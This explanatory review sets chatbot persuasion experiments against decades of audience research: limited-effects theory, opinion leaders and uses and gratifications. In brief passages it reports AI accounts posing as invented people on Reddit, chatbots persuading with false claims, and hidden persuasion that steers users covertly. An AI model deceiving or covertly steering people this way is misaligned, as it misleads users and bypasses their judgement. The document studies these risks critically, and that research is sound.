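# From limited media effects to active audiences: what audience research implies for the risk of persuasion by conversational AI

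## What is being asked, and how persuasion is measured

Conversational AI, such as ChatGPT, is software that uses a large language model to answer a person turn by turn, in text or speech. Hundreds of millions of people talk with these chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and researchers have begun to measure how much a chatbot can change a person's attitudes. Since the 1940s, media researchers have studied how newspapers, radio and television affect public opinion. Many of them concluded that mass media mostly reinforce existing opinions and seldom convert people, a view known as the limited-effects model.

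The two bodies of work are hard to reconcile. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that one short text conversation with a chatbot moved paid participants about 13 points, on a 100-point scale, towards its side of a UK policy question. Elite competitive debaters moved participants less. Yet political campaigns spend heavily and shift few votes. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, attributes the difference to attention, arguing that getting someone's attention is harder than changing their mind once they are in a conversation. Hovland (1959), in *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change*, was trying to resolve the mismatch between experiments and surveys before chatbots existed.

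### Two inferences from an active audience

Much of the later research on media assumes an active audience, one that selects, interprets and uses media for its own ends and does not simply absorb messages. Livingstone (2015), in *Active audiences?*, notes a long-running dispute about how much power this gives people over media influence. For conversational AI, the assumption supports two opposite conclusions.

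One view is that being active protects people from persuasion. Someone who ignores most messages, interprets the rest in their own way and rejects whatever doesn't fit is hard to persuade, and a more skilled speaker would not obviously change that. The other view is that active audiences are more exposed to persuasion by chatbots. People choose to use a chatbot, usually to ask a question, and they read the reply closely because they asked for it. Many also trust it.

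There is some evidence for the second view. In the UK experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but they stayed for seven on average. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan and Verberne, 2026) tested an AI assistant that argued against expert recommendations in everyday tasks. Participants who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded, and the results suggest that users defer to an assistant more readily than to an expert. But the correlation doesn't show that trust increases persuasion, because people may come to trust an adviser after finding the advice convincing.

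### Four kinds of activity

The word "active" covers at least four things that people do. They choose media, as when a viewer changes the channel or skips an advertisement. They interpret messages, so two viewers of the same news bulletin can understand it differently. They argue back, silently or aloud, which psychologists call counterarguing. With a chatbot, they also start and steer the conversation.

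With conversational AI, the only new form of audience activity is starting and steering the exchange. Television viewers cannot change a broadcast by responding to it. A chatbot user can choose the topic, ask for evidence, ask for the other side of the case or drop the subject, and the software bases its next message on what the user has just typed. Doorstep canvassers have always worked this way, but only with one household at a time.

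It is unclear whether this favours the user or the chatbot. A user who steers the conversation can test a claim in ways a newspaper reader could not. But a chatbot can answer an objection that would have led a television viewer to dismiss the message. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, instructed their chatbot to anticipate counterarguments and adapt its approach to each reply. The older kinds of audience activity also vary in their effects, since avoidance, distraction and scepticism tend to block a message, whereas attention and involvement tend to make it more persuasive.

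Choosing a medium and starting an exchange determine whether a person enters a persuasive conversation, while interpreting, arguing back and steering affect how much the conversation changes their views. A finding about whether people enter such conversations is therefore not evidence about how much they are persuaded in them.

### Units of attitude change

The 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues followed the usual procedure. Each participant rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100 on three items, which the researchers averaged. The participant then had a conversation and answered the same items again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. The effect given exposure is the difference between the two groups' average attitudes afterwards, adjusted for their initial attitudes.

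The control group matters because people's answers drift when they are asked the same question twice. They may have thought about the issue between the two, or guessed what the researcher hopes to see. A before-and-after comparison without a control group counts this drift as persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, includes both studies that compare groups and studies that compare each person's answers before and after.

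If 100 people each move up by 10 points on such a scale, the average effect is 10 points. The average is also 10 if 90 people do not move and ten go from 0 to 100. A campaign manager would regard these two outcomes very differently, so an effect of 10 points should not be read as one person in ten changing sides.

Some researchers therefore report the share of people who switch sides. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among participants who began opposed to the stance, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group. Such figures are vivid, but they depend on where people start. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 counts as having switched, but a much larger move from 5 to 45 doesn't count. The 48% also isn't adjusted for opponents who would have switched after a neutral chat.

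The choice of unit can change how large an experiment's effect seems. Chen and colleagues asked Americans about benefits for undocumented immigrants on five-point scales. Their chatbot raised scores on an index of three questions by 0.363 points, about 9% of the scale's range. On one of those questions, about college tuition, the share in favour rose by about 13 percentage points.

To compare results across scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around their average. Srinivasan (2025), in *When Audiences Can Tune Out*, found that a National Rifle Association advertisement lowered support for gun control by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. The standard deviation was 1.37, so the effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation. This conversion makes the same shift look smaller in a more divided public. For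 example, a shift of 10 points is half a standard deviation if the standard deviation is 20, but only a quarter if it is 40.

The choice of issue also affects the figure. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) chose 60 policy stances because AI had proved persuasive on them in earlier work. That is sensible for a study of what weakens persuasion, but the average shift on those stances does not show how persuasive AI is on political issues in general.

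Another doubt is whether movement on a survey scale matters. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), the political scientist John Zaller looks back on his own theory of public opinion and cites evidence that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions in surveys but give those positions little weight when they vote. Some chatbot researchers therefore measure what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues recorded how much of a £1 bonus people gave to charity. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports the share of participants who chose a sponsored product, and whether they would then give it up for cash.

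### Receiving, accepting and the accounting formula

Zaller's theory also offers the most useful way to divide the problem. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, treats opinion change as two steps: a person must receive a message and then accept it. *The RAS Model*, a test of the theory on a Canadian election, explains that reception depends above all on political awareness, so people who follow politics get the message while inattentive people mostly miss it. At the acceptance step, people resist arguments that clash with their predispositions, but only if they know enough to notice the clash, according to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a course handout.

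Awareness thus makes people more likely to receive a message, but can make them less likely to accept it. In an invented example, if 10% of inattentive people receive a message and 80% of those accept it, 8% change their minds. If 90% of highly attentive people receive it and 10% of those accept it, 9% change their minds. If both rates are 50% for moderately attentive people, 25% do. The people who are easiest to persuade once a message reaches them are therefore not necessarily the ones a campaign persuades most often.

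Chen and colleagues brought the two steps to chatbots, and complained that earlier studies had measured acceptance and skipped reception. Adding time to their two steps gives an accounting formula:

average shift in a population = reach × effect given exposure × persistence

Reach is the share of the population that receives the message or enters the conversation. Persistence is the share of the initial change that remains at a later measurement. If 2% of voters talk with a campaign's chatbot, which moves them 12 points on average, and 40% of that change lasts until election day, the electorate moves by 0.02 × 12 × 0.4, or about 0.1 points. An advertisement that reaches 60% of voters and moves them one point, with 20% of that change lasting, moves the electorate slightly more, by 0.12 points.

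Reach can be very low in practice. Chen and colleagues ran advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw one, 73 (under 1%) had a conversation in which they made at least two statements. But reach need not come from advertising. If people already consult a chatbot daily for their own reasons, a small effect per conversation could outweigh a large one that hardly anyone encounters.

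Estimates of persistence are hard to interpret without knowing when the effect was measured. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36–42% of the effect remained one month after the conversations. In the 2026 experiments, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, so about a seventh remained. Zaller's model offers one reason to expect some decline, which is that people asked for an opinion draw on whatever considerations come to mind, and recent ones come most readily. A survey straight after a conversation measures opinion when the chatbot's arguments are most recent. Persistence also depends on which outcome is measured. In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, 57% of the shift in the three-question index remained after five weeks, but only about 40% of the rise in support on the tuition question did.

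The formula covers a single exposure, but people may talk with a chatbot hundreds of times, and nobody yet knows whether the effects add up. It also covers only one side's messages. Zaller included two opposing flows of communication in his 1991 model because each side may persuade some people while overall opinion barely changes.

### The chooser problem

A more serious difficulty is that reach and effect are not independent. Most chatbot studies are assigned-exposure experiments, in which the researcher decides who receives the message, so they measure an average effect over all participants. Outside the laboratory, only some of those people would have started the conversation, and they may respond quite differently from the rest.

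Imagine 100 people, of whom 20 would talk with a political chatbot if they came across one. The figures below are invented.

| | Effect on the 20 choosers | Effect on the 80 others | Average when all 100 must talk | Shift across all 100 when only choosers talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers resist | 2 points | 12 points | 10 points | 0.4 points |
| Choosers are receptive | 22 points | 7 points | 10 points | 4.4 points |

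An assigned-exposure experiment would measure an effect of 10 points in both worlds. An analyst who multiplied that by a reach of 20% would predict a population shift of 2 points, which is five times the true figure in one world and less than half of it in the other. People who draw rival inferences about active audiences are disagreeing about which row is closer to the truth.

A choice experiment can tell them apart. Gaines and Kuklinski (2011), in *Experimental Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Related to Self‐Selection*, proposed keeping random assignment and adding a group whose members choose for themselves. People in the free-choice group who decline the conversation have the same experience as they would in the control group, so any difference between the two groups' averages comes from the choosers. Dividing that difference by the share of choosers gives the effect on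 them. If 20% choose the conversation, and the averages are 50 in the control group and 54.4 in the free-choice group, the effect on choosers is 4.4 ÷ 0.2 = 22 points. The method assumes that being free to choose does not itself change anyone's opinion.

*How Does Treatment Self-Selection Affect Inferences About Political Communication?* (Leeper, 2017) found that random assignment masked differences between people who would have picked different messages. Srinivasan asked 883 Americans the lowest payment they would accept to watch a one-minute advertisement. An advertisement for gun control had no clear average effect on how highly viewers ranked the issue. Among the most willing third of viewers, it raised the ranking by 0.33 places out of five (margin of error 0.01 to 0.66). This is suggestive at best, and the opposing advertisement worked about equally well on willing and reluctant viewers.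 People who would choose a message therefore sometimes respond to it differently from people who would not, but data are needed to tell whether they are more or less persuaded.

Existing chatbot experiments fall between the two designs. Their participants volunteered for paid surveys rather than seeking out a political argument, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would not opt into such conversations may respond differently. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found their survey participants more willing to engage than people who arrived through Meta advertisements. The survey figure may therefore be too high for campaign use, but the comparison provides little evidence about people who bring their own question to a chatbot.

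### Persuasion and manipulation

None of these measures shows how a person's mind was changed. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. On this account, a large effect is not in itself harmful. It may be welcome, for example, when a chatbot uses sound evidence to persuade someone to give up a false belief.

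A single case can fall on both sides of the line. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, some under invented identities, and tailored them to personal traits inferred from users' posting histories. Readers could inspect the arguments but not who was making them, and an argument from personal experience is worthless if the person does not exist.

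People can also fail to inspect reasons that are, in principle, open to inspection. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI made roughly 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

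Persuasion by an AI can be overt or hidden, whatever the quality of its reasons. In overt persuasion, the AI openly argues for a position. In hidden persuasion, it steers the user towards a position without saying so, in a conversation the user began for another purpose. Either kind can rely on true statements or lies. But users who do not know that a chatbot has an aim have less reason to check what it tells them, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that disclosing the intent to persuade reduces the effect.

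## The 1940 Erie County voter study and the limited-effects model

The limited-effects model rests largely on a study of Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign, when Franklin Roosevelt ran for a third term against the Republican Wendell Willkie. A team led by the Columbia University sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld wanted to know how people decide on a vote and what newspapers and radio contribute to the decision. Its book, *The People's Choice* (1944), was later published in Greek as *H επιλογή του πολίτη* (Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet, 2025).

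### Seven months with the same voters

In May, interviewers called at every fourth house in the county and selected about 3,000 people to represent it. The researchers drew four matched groups of 600 from these people. They interviewed one group, the panel, every month until just after the election. They went back to each of the other groups only once, in July, August or October, to check whether repeated interviewing was changing the panel. Repeated interviewing made panel members slightly more interested in the election and somewhat more likely to vote than the rest of the county, but their votes split between the parties in the same proportions as the rest of the county's.

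Ordinary polls question different people each time, so they miss individual changes that cancel out. In October, 42% of panel members with a voting intention meant to vote Democratic, and in November 41% of those who voted did so. But of the 483 people interviewed both times, 65 did not do what they had said they would.

The study's best-known result comes from comparing people's preferences in May and October. Of every 100 people, 64 already preferred a party in May. By October, 53 of them still preferred it, six had become undecided and five had switched to the other party. Lazarsfeld and colleagues called keeping a preference "reinforcement". They used "conversion" for switching to the other party, or for choosing a party that people of one's background usually opposed. The remaining 36 people were undecided in May, and those who then chose the party their background predicted were cases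 of "activation".

The study's design cannot establish that the campaign reinforced voters' preferences. The control groups were interviewed less often, but they were still exposed to the campaign. With no unexposed voters for comparison, the researchers could not tell how many of the 53 would have wavered without it. Some interviews suggest that the campaign steadied people. One young Democrat, for example, was encouraged by a Roosevelt speech about how few banks had failed during his presidency. But most people who kept their preference may have had no reason to change it. The lack of an unexposed group also means that the five who switched do not measure the campaign's effect on people exposed to it.

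The campaign also had some effect. In the 42 months between the 1936 election and May 1940, 21% of Roosevelt's earlier supporters left the Democrats. Another 8% left during the six months of the campaign, more than double the earlier monthly rate. Germany overran western Europe in those same months, so the speeches and newspapers cannot explain all of the increase.

### Why so few people changed sides

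Lazarsfeld and colleagues attributed the stability to characteristics people had before the campaign. They built an index of political predisposition from economic position, religion and place of residence. Prosperous rural Protestants leaned Republican, while poorer Catholics in town leaned Democratic. About 70% of people voted the way others with the same characteristics tended to vote.

Predispositions also shaped what people read and heard. About two-thirds of the voters who kept the same party throughout saw more propaganda from their own side than from the other, and roughly one in five saw more from the other side. The keenest partisans were the most selective. Even undecided voters mostly saw or heard material that suited their background, though not always by choice. A farmer read farm papers, which happened to be Republican, and a factory worker heard his workmates praise Roosevelt.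 "Selective exposure" therefore covers both what people choose and what they encounter through their surroundings, and the study could not separate the two.

Heavy users of campaign news had mostly made up their minds already, and the people most open to conversion read and heard the least of it. Campaign news therefore had its greatest reach among the people it was likely to affect least. In this respect, Erie County resembles the hypothetical world in which people who choose a message resist it.

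Voters who did encounter the other side's material were more likely to vote for its candidate. Later scholars, including Maxwell McCombs and Steven Chaffee, re-examined the data of Lazarsfeld and colleagues. Among undecided Republicans who followed Republican media, 15% voted for Roosevelt, compared with 47% of Republicans who followed Democratic media. The gap is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't isolate the media's influence, because Republicans who were already warming to Roosevelt had more reason to listen to him.

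### Opinion leaders and the Decatur study

The Erie County team concluded that face-to-face contact did more than the media to change minds. In October, 65 panel members said they would not vote, and 59 of them did not. The other six voted Republican, and all said that a party worker had visited them at the last moment. Six people is a small sample, and the visits more clearly changed whether they voted than what they believed, but broadcasts and newspapers had not persuaded them to vote.

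Lazarsfeld and colleagues argued that talk has an advantage over radio and print because much of it has no persuasive purpose, speakers can adapt when they meet resistance, agreement earns social rewards, and people trust someone they know. Conversational AI shares some of these strengths, though agreeing with software does not win a neighbour's approval. The book that founded the limited-effects model therefore credited conversation with an influence that it denied to broadcasting, so its results for radio and print are a poor guide to conversational AI.

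The team also suggested that ideas often pass from the media to "opinion leaders", whom others ask for advice, and from them to people who pay less attention. Katz (1987), in *Communications Research Since Lazarsfeld*, calls this two-step flow a "brilliant afterthought". The team had not interviewed the opinion leaders.

Lazarsfeld tried to fill the gap with a study in Decatur, Illinois, in the summer of 1945, which he and Elihu Katz published as *Personal Influence* (1955). Interviewers asked women about recent changes in their shopping, fashions, film-going and opinions on public affairs. They asked who had influenced each change, then tried to trace the people named and get their accounts too.

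The results for politics were weak. In *Media Sociology*, the sociologist Todd Gitlin (1978) reexamines the figures and points out that 58% of the changes in opinion on public affairs involved no personal contact that the women could remember. When the interviewers found the supposed political influencers, only 37% confirmed the role, compared with 71% for shopping. Gitlin concludes that the two-step theory is more wrong than right for public affairs.

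That may go too far, since people forget conversations, and a change without a remembered one need not have come from the media. The fieldwork also took place at an unusual time. Lingua Franca's *Do the People Choose?* recounts how C. Wright Mills, who ran it, rewrote questions in August 1945 as two atomic bombs fell and Japan surrendered. Most people probably learned of such major news without an opinion leader's help. Still, the Decatur study supports the two-step flow much better for choices of breakfast cereal than for politics.

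### Klapper's rule and its exceptions

Joseph Klapper, a student of Lazarsfeld who later headed research at CBS Television, turned such findings into general rules. He published a version in *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication* (Klapper, 1957) and a fuller one in his book *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). He noted that reinforcement was about ten times as common as conversion in Erie County, and nine times as common in a 1948 study of voters in Elmira, New York. By 1963, his rule was that mass communication is "rarely, if ever, the prime mover" (Klapper, 1963).

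According to the 1957 article, media messages reach people through other influences, such as existing opinions, selective exposure, family and friends, and trusted opinion leaders. These influences usually favour what a person already thinks, so the message strengthens that view. On this account, an audience resists persuasion largely because of its circumstances, and its resistance can disappear if they change.

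Klapper named two situations in which the media do change minds. In the first, the usual influences are absent, as on a new issue, when people have no opinion to defend, their friends have no settled view and opinion leaders are not ready to lead. In the second, the usual influences themselves push towards change. German and North Korean soldiers ignored American propaganda while their units held together, but became receptive when the units broke up and loyalty no longer helped them survive. Klapper also allowed for some direct effects, such as learning a slogan through repetition. He limited his account of persuasion to short campaigns, leaving out most advertising and the slow formation of values.

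Later accounts often drop these qualifications. Papacharissi, in *Uses and Gratifications*, notes that even the 1960 book did not dismiss all media effects. The exception for new issues is large. In a later passage that Gitlin quotes, Klapper guesses that fewer than 2% of Americans knew Fidel Castro's name a few months before he took power. A year later, he says, most had much the same opinion of Castro, which they could have got only from the media. Gitlin replies that people constantly have to judge political situations they had barely heard of the day before. The same exception covers an experiment in which a chatbot discusses a policy that participants have hardly considered, so a large effect there would fit Klapper's rules.

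### The disputed history of the "hypodermic needle"

Textbooks often say that scholars of the 1920s and 1930s believed the media injected ideas into a passive public, as if with a hypodermic needle, until Lazarsfeld's team found that media effects were limited. Klapper wrote in 1957 of a shift away from the idea of a "hypodermic effect", and *Personal Influence* contains a similar history.

The media historian Jefferson Pooley and others have argued that this earlier era was largely constructed afterwards. Katz's recollections support them. He doubts that the Erie County researchers were surprised to find that the media were not all-powerful, and he accepts that empirical research was never guided by "mass society" theory, which pictured isolated individuals at the mercy of the media. He takes some of the blame, because in his doctoral dissertation, which became the first part of *Personal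 Influence*, he had traced the researchers' expectations to that theory. But he maintains that the picture was common among political and cultural thinkers of the time.

The dispute matters because "limited" is a relative term. Media influence is limited compared with a force that changes everybody at once, as is almost any other influence. Yet Katz himself observes that influencing a very small number of votes can decide a winner-take-all election.

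Peter Simonson, another historian of the field, has argued that the limited-effects model was itself partly an invention of its critics. His argument has some merit. In 1948 Lazarsfeld published a scheme, which Katz describes, for sixteen kinds of communications research, ranging from the immediate effect of a single broadcast to the effect of a technology on whole institutions. Lazarsfeld also warned that short-term studies could never trace how the media, over a lifetime, emphasise some parts of the social world and conceal others. But Klapper himself wrote the general rule of limited effects, and applied it to public taste and delinquency as well as to votes. The critics exaggerated by treating that rule as everything Lazarsfeld's group thought worth studying.

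### Influence that attitude change misses

Gitlin mainly objects to what researchers chose to measure. The Decatur interviewers looked for influence only where a woman said she had changed her mind. If an article stopped her from changing it, she counted as uninfluenced. Gitlin argues that opinions that stay the same also need explaining, especially where the media have helped to form them. On this view, reinforcement is a substantial effect because it can turn a passing attitude into a lasting outlook and prepare people to act on it.

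Gitlin also objects to treating opinion leaders as rivals of the media. Decatur's "experts" were people whom others trusted because they kept up with the news, so journalists had already selected the news they passed on. Gitlin compares treating them as rivals to studying the influence of streets on deaths during a flood. Katz answers that opinion leaders also interpret and filter the news. Both points can be true, since a well-informed neighbour may talk people out of a newspaper's view of a strike even though the newspaper got them discussing it.

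Research on agenda-setting took up that second kind of influence. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw proposed in 1972 that the media influence which issues people think about, even where they fail to change people's opinions. If the news covers drugs heavily and foreign affairs only a little, people may judge a president by his record on drugs. Katz thinks this is compatible with Klapper's argument. Agenda-setting reaches people as information, so they are less likely to resist it than they are to resist persuasion. A chatbot could avoid resistance in the same way when it selects which considerations to mention in a neutral-looking answer.

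Other researchers looked for effects that build up over years. George Gerbner and Larry Gross argued in 1976 that television cultivates a picture of a dangerous world in need of law and order. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people who fear isolation keep quiet when the media make their view seem to be losing support, and she called for a return to theories of powerful media. In both accounts, people have little contact with others who might correct the impression the media give them. Katz reports fierce disputes over the methods of both. Cumulative effects are hard to establish because heavy viewers differ from light viewers in many other ways and hardly anyone grows up without television.

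Katz defends a narrower claim than the one textbooks draw from the older findings. He holds that short campaigns seldom produce massive changes in opinion, and that research up to 1987 continued to support this, whatever advertisers and politicians believed. He had helped to write the work he was defending, but his critics offer little counter-evidence on this point, since Gitlin's objections mostly concern other kinds of influence. Katz also argues that if the media's great power lies in preventing change, as Gitlin claims, someone has to show that change would have come faster without them, and it is hard to see how. Critics who saw the media as protecting the status quo also could not easily explain the rise of feminism.

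### The conditions behind small effects

Lowery and De Fleur note in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* that the time and place of the Erie County study limit how far its findings apply. Conversions were rare in large part because of three features of that setting, which a new medium may or may not reproduce.

Voters could hear both sides of the campaign, although more Republican material was in circulation. Sandusky, the county seat, had three newspapers with differing loyalties, and anyone with a radio could listen to Roosevelt. Lazarsfeld and colleagues doubted that many people would keep their opinions under constant hostile argument, and cited the European dictatorships. Klapper likewise thought unopposed propaganda was widely effective. In a conversation with a persuasive chatbot, the opposing case comes up only if the user already knows it, asks for it or encounters it elsewhere.

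Voters also lived among people who shared their views. Klapper cites experiments by Harold Kelley and Edmund Volkart in which people tended to reject a message that contradicted their group's norms, particularly if they valued belonging to the group. Chatbot users have families and colleagues too, but they often talk to the software alone. They may not hear a friend's objection until later, or at all if they never mention the conversation.

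Finally, people could choose their media and usually knew what they were choosing. A Democrat in 1940 knew before switching on the radio that a Willkie speech would favour Willkie. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a tax proposal has no such warning if the answer is slanted. Experiments that assign people a message remove this choice, and many present only one side to a person sitting alone. A large effect in such an experiment is therefore compatible with the small number of conversions in Erie County, where all three protections were in place.

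## Uses and gratifications research and the active audience

The Erie County team studied how newspapers and radio affected voters. Lazarsfeld's colleagues at Columbia also wanted to know what people got out of the media they chose. Their interviews with radio listeners began the uses and gratifications tradition, in which researchers study what people do with media and which needs they meet by using them. Studies in this tradition only partly support the conclusion readers often draw from it, that audiences are hard to persuade.

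### What radio serials did for their listeners

At least twenty million American women followed daytime radio serials in the early 1940s. The psychologist Herta Herzog studied these listeners in a chapter of *Radio Research 1942–1943* (Lazarsfeld and Stanton, 1944). She compared listeners with non-listeners in four surveys, including the Erie County study and a survey of 5,325 women in Iowa, and found little evidence for the common view that lonely women used the stories to fill a gap in their lives. In Erie County, 46% of listeners and 47% of non-listeners belonged to clubs or similar organisations. Listeners were not unusually anxious either, since 15% of them in Iowa thought they worried more than other women, compared with 14% of non-listeners. Listeners had less schooling on average than non-listeners and relied more on radio for election information.

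A hundred long interviews had suggested that the serials attracted listeners in three ways: emotional release, such as the chance to cry, wishful thinking, and advice. Few people had suspected that listeners wanted advice, so in 1942 the Iowa interviewers asked women whether the serials helped them deal with problems in their lives. Of about 2,500 listeners, 41% said yes and 28% said no. The rest had never thought about it that way, did not know or would not answer. Women who thought they worried more than others were more likely to say the serials helped. Among listeners with a high school education, 50% of these women said so, compared with 37% of those who thought they worried less.

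Some 150 further case studies from New York and Pittsburgh show what the help consisted of. One mother had learned from the character Bess Johnson to take something away from her children when they misbehaved, rather than slap them as other mothers did. Another listener went to a doctor about her weight because a character had done so, but put off the diet until the following week. One woman said the serials taught people how to be good, but also said she refused to listen to *The Goldbergs* because its characters were Jewish.

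These are listeners' own reports of being helped, and devoted listeners had reason to speak well of their favourite programmes. Herzog doubted that all the advice was sound, or that it reached people's basic attitudes. Still, the interviews fit neither a passive audience nor a well-protected one. The women chose the serials and took what they wanted from them, and some wanted to be told how to behave. Herzog thought this gave the writers a serious responsibility. She also thought the US government was justified in using the serials to carry war messages, which meant persuading people through a programme they had chosen for another reason.

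### From the obstinate audience to a research programme

Raymond Bauer gave the tradition one of its best-known phrases in "The Obstinate Audience", a paper he presented to psychologists in 1963 and published the next year. Bauer saw communication as an exchange in which people give their attention and expect something in return, rather than as something one side does to the other. Klapper (1963), in *Mass Communication Research*, sums up the idea as the discovery that audiences affect communications as well as being affected by them.

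The radio serials are a good example. Rudolf Arnheim, who analysed their content for the same 1944 volume as Herzog, describes producers who studied listeners' letters, measured audiences by telephone and had plots written to order. An audience that is obstinate in this sense gets programmes that suit it. But a communicator who learns what people want may also become better at persuading them, so Bauer's exchange does not always favour the audience.

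Klapper welcomed studies of how people use media, but complained that many of them stopped too soon. Finding that women take advice from a serial does not establish its effect unless someone also shows that they then handle their problems better or worse. People who watch the news to feel informed may end up better informed, or the feeling may stop them from finding out more. Klapper also wanted researchers to establish exactly what satisfied people. Some housewives left the radio on as a link with the outside world while they were in the basement with the washing machine and could not hear it, so their satisfaction did not come from the content.

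A decade later, Katz, Blumler and Gurevitch turned this scattered work into a programme in *Uses and Gratifications Research* (1973–74). They argued that the early studies had listed gratifications without looking for connections between them, and so had not produced a theory. They proposed starting with the social and psychological origins of people's needs, then tracing how those needs led to expectations of the media, to what people watched or read, and finally to the satisfaction they got and any "other consequences, perhaps mostly unintended ones". The original programme therefore included media effects, though as its last step.

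Montgomery College's *Uses and Gratifications Theory* lists the five assumptions behind the programme:

1. The audience is active. Much media use has a goal, and people have expectations about what a given kind of content will offer them.
2. Audience members take the initiative in connecting a need with a medium, which strongly limits any theory that content has a "straight-line effect" on attitudes and behaviour.
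3. Media compete with other ways of meeting the same needs, and meet only some human needs.
4. People know their own motives well enough to report them, or at least to recognise them when an interviewer puts them in familiar words.
5. Researchers should suspend judgement on the cultural value of the media while they explore what audiences want.

Three of the five assumptions describe how people come to use a medium. The one about self-knowledge justifies a method, and the one about cultural value is a rule for researchers. None of the five is about how much a message influences someone who has chosen to receive it.

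### How a typical study measures needs and use

Katz, Gurevitch and Haas (1973), in *On the Use of the Mass Media for Important Things*, show how researchers applied the assumptions. They collected needs that earlier writers had said the media satisfy, added some of their own, and reduced the list to 35 statements. Interviewers then presented these statements to a representative sample of 1,500 Israeli adults.

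Interviewers followed the same steps for each need. They might ask how important it was to someone to keep track of how well the government was doing its job. People who called this very or somewhat important then said how much listening to the radio helped them do it. The interviewer repeated the question for television, newspapers, books and films, leaving out any medium the person never used. If a medium did not help, the interviewer asked whether it got in the way. Finally, people could name anything else that helped them more.

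Newspapers were the most helpful medium for 19 of the 35 needs, especially those concerning politics and society. Books were the most helpful for knowing oneself and films for being entertained. Television ranked first for only three needs: killing time, spending time with the family and being in a festive mood. Radio ranked first for none, although almost everyone had one. Friends often helped more than any medium with personal needs, such as raising one's morale. People relied on the media most for learning what the world thought of Israel, but even then only 43% said that nothing else helped.

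The survey recorded how helpful people thought a medium was, but did not observe them using it or test whether it changed their opinions. Katz and his co-authors concede that their list contained many political needs, which may have favoured newspapers. They still describe such research as ultimately an attempt to understand effects. Some of the needs they listed show why, such as the need to know "the true qualities of our leaders". Someone who relies on a newspaper for that is using it for their own purpose, but is also letting it influence their opinion of those leaders.

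### Choosing a message and interpreting it

Researchers in a separate tradition, which grew out of British cultural studies, saw audiences as active in how they interpret a message after it reaches them. Stuart Hall argued in the 1970s that programme makers encode a preferred meaning, which viewers may decode in different ways. They may accept that meaning, accept it in general but adapt it to their own circumstances, or reject it and interpret the programme from an opposing point of view. David Morley tested the idea by showing the BBC programme *Nationwide* to groups that included managers, apprentices, students and trade unionists, and recording their discussions. The groups interpreted the same broadcast differently, and social class alone did not explain the differences.

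Uses and gratifications research calls people active when they choose media to meet their needs, whereas Hall and Morley used the word for how people interpret a message. A person who picks a news bulletin to find out about a strike is active in the first sense, even if they believe every word of it. A viewer who did not choose the channel but takes the strikers' side against the presenter is active in Hall's sense. Evidence that people choose their media therefore does not show that they interpret them critically.

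Livingstone (2006), in *On the influence of 'Personal Influence' on the study of audiences*, describes several attempts by Katz to bring the two traditions together. One was a study with Tamar Liebes of how viewers from different cultural backgrounds understood the American serial *Dallas*. Livingstone also criticises the "heroic narrative" in which cultural studies freed audiences from the power of the media. That criticism seems fair, because Hall's scheme includes viewers who accept the preferred meaning and so allows for strong influence as well as resistance.

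### Why an active audience can still be persuaded

The claim that audiences are active implies small media effects only with a further premise. Klapper supplied one in 1957, when he wrote that people's predispositions, and the selective exposure that follows from them, form "a kind of protective net" around them. This protection works if people use their freedom to defend opinions they already hold, as partisans often do. But someone who wants to know which of two pension plans is better may have no opinion to defend. That person can ignore advice, but is more likely to look for an adviser they trust and listen closely.

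The assumption that the audience takes the initiative counts against a theory in which the same content affects everyone in the same way. It doesn't imply that effects are small, because effects that vary from person to person can still be large on average.

Melvin DeFleur and Sandra Ball-Rokeach developed media dependency theory in 1976. In this theory, active use of a medium helps to create its influence, because people come to depend on a medium that meets their needs, particularly if it meets several of them. As Montgomery College explains, both the dependence and the medium's influence should be greater when people have fewer alternatives. On this theory, the competition between media that uses and gratifications researchers describe protects people only as long as they have other media to turn to.

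Evidence from elections is mixed. Jay Blumler and Denis McQuail studied television in the British general election of 1964, asking why people watched political broadcasts as well as how the broadcasts affected them. A study of the 1959 election had found that viewers learned about party politics without changing their allegiance. In *The viewer's vote*, a review of Blumler and McQuail's book, Hood (1968) reports that television again had no marked influence on how people voted. But attitudes towards the Liberals, then the third party, became more favourable, and Liberal candidates gained a little from this change.

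Most viewers in the study said they watched the broadcasts to learn what the parties planned and to follow the issues. They wanted material that would help them judge, and 68% favoured televised debates between the party leaders because these would show the leaders' qualities. They considered television the most impartial and trustworthy medium, but they distrusted party propaganda and disliked talks in which no one challenged the politician.

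The same viewers were therefore sceptical of the parties but trusted television. Hood suggested that politicians would be more likely to sway people by appearing on general political programmes than by making party broadcasts. On this view, viewers' scepticism depended on their recognising an attempt to persuade. The study cannot show how much of the Liberals' gain came from television, because other things also happened during the campaign. But it gives little reason to expect that people who seek information will be as wary of an apparently neutral source as they are of a party.

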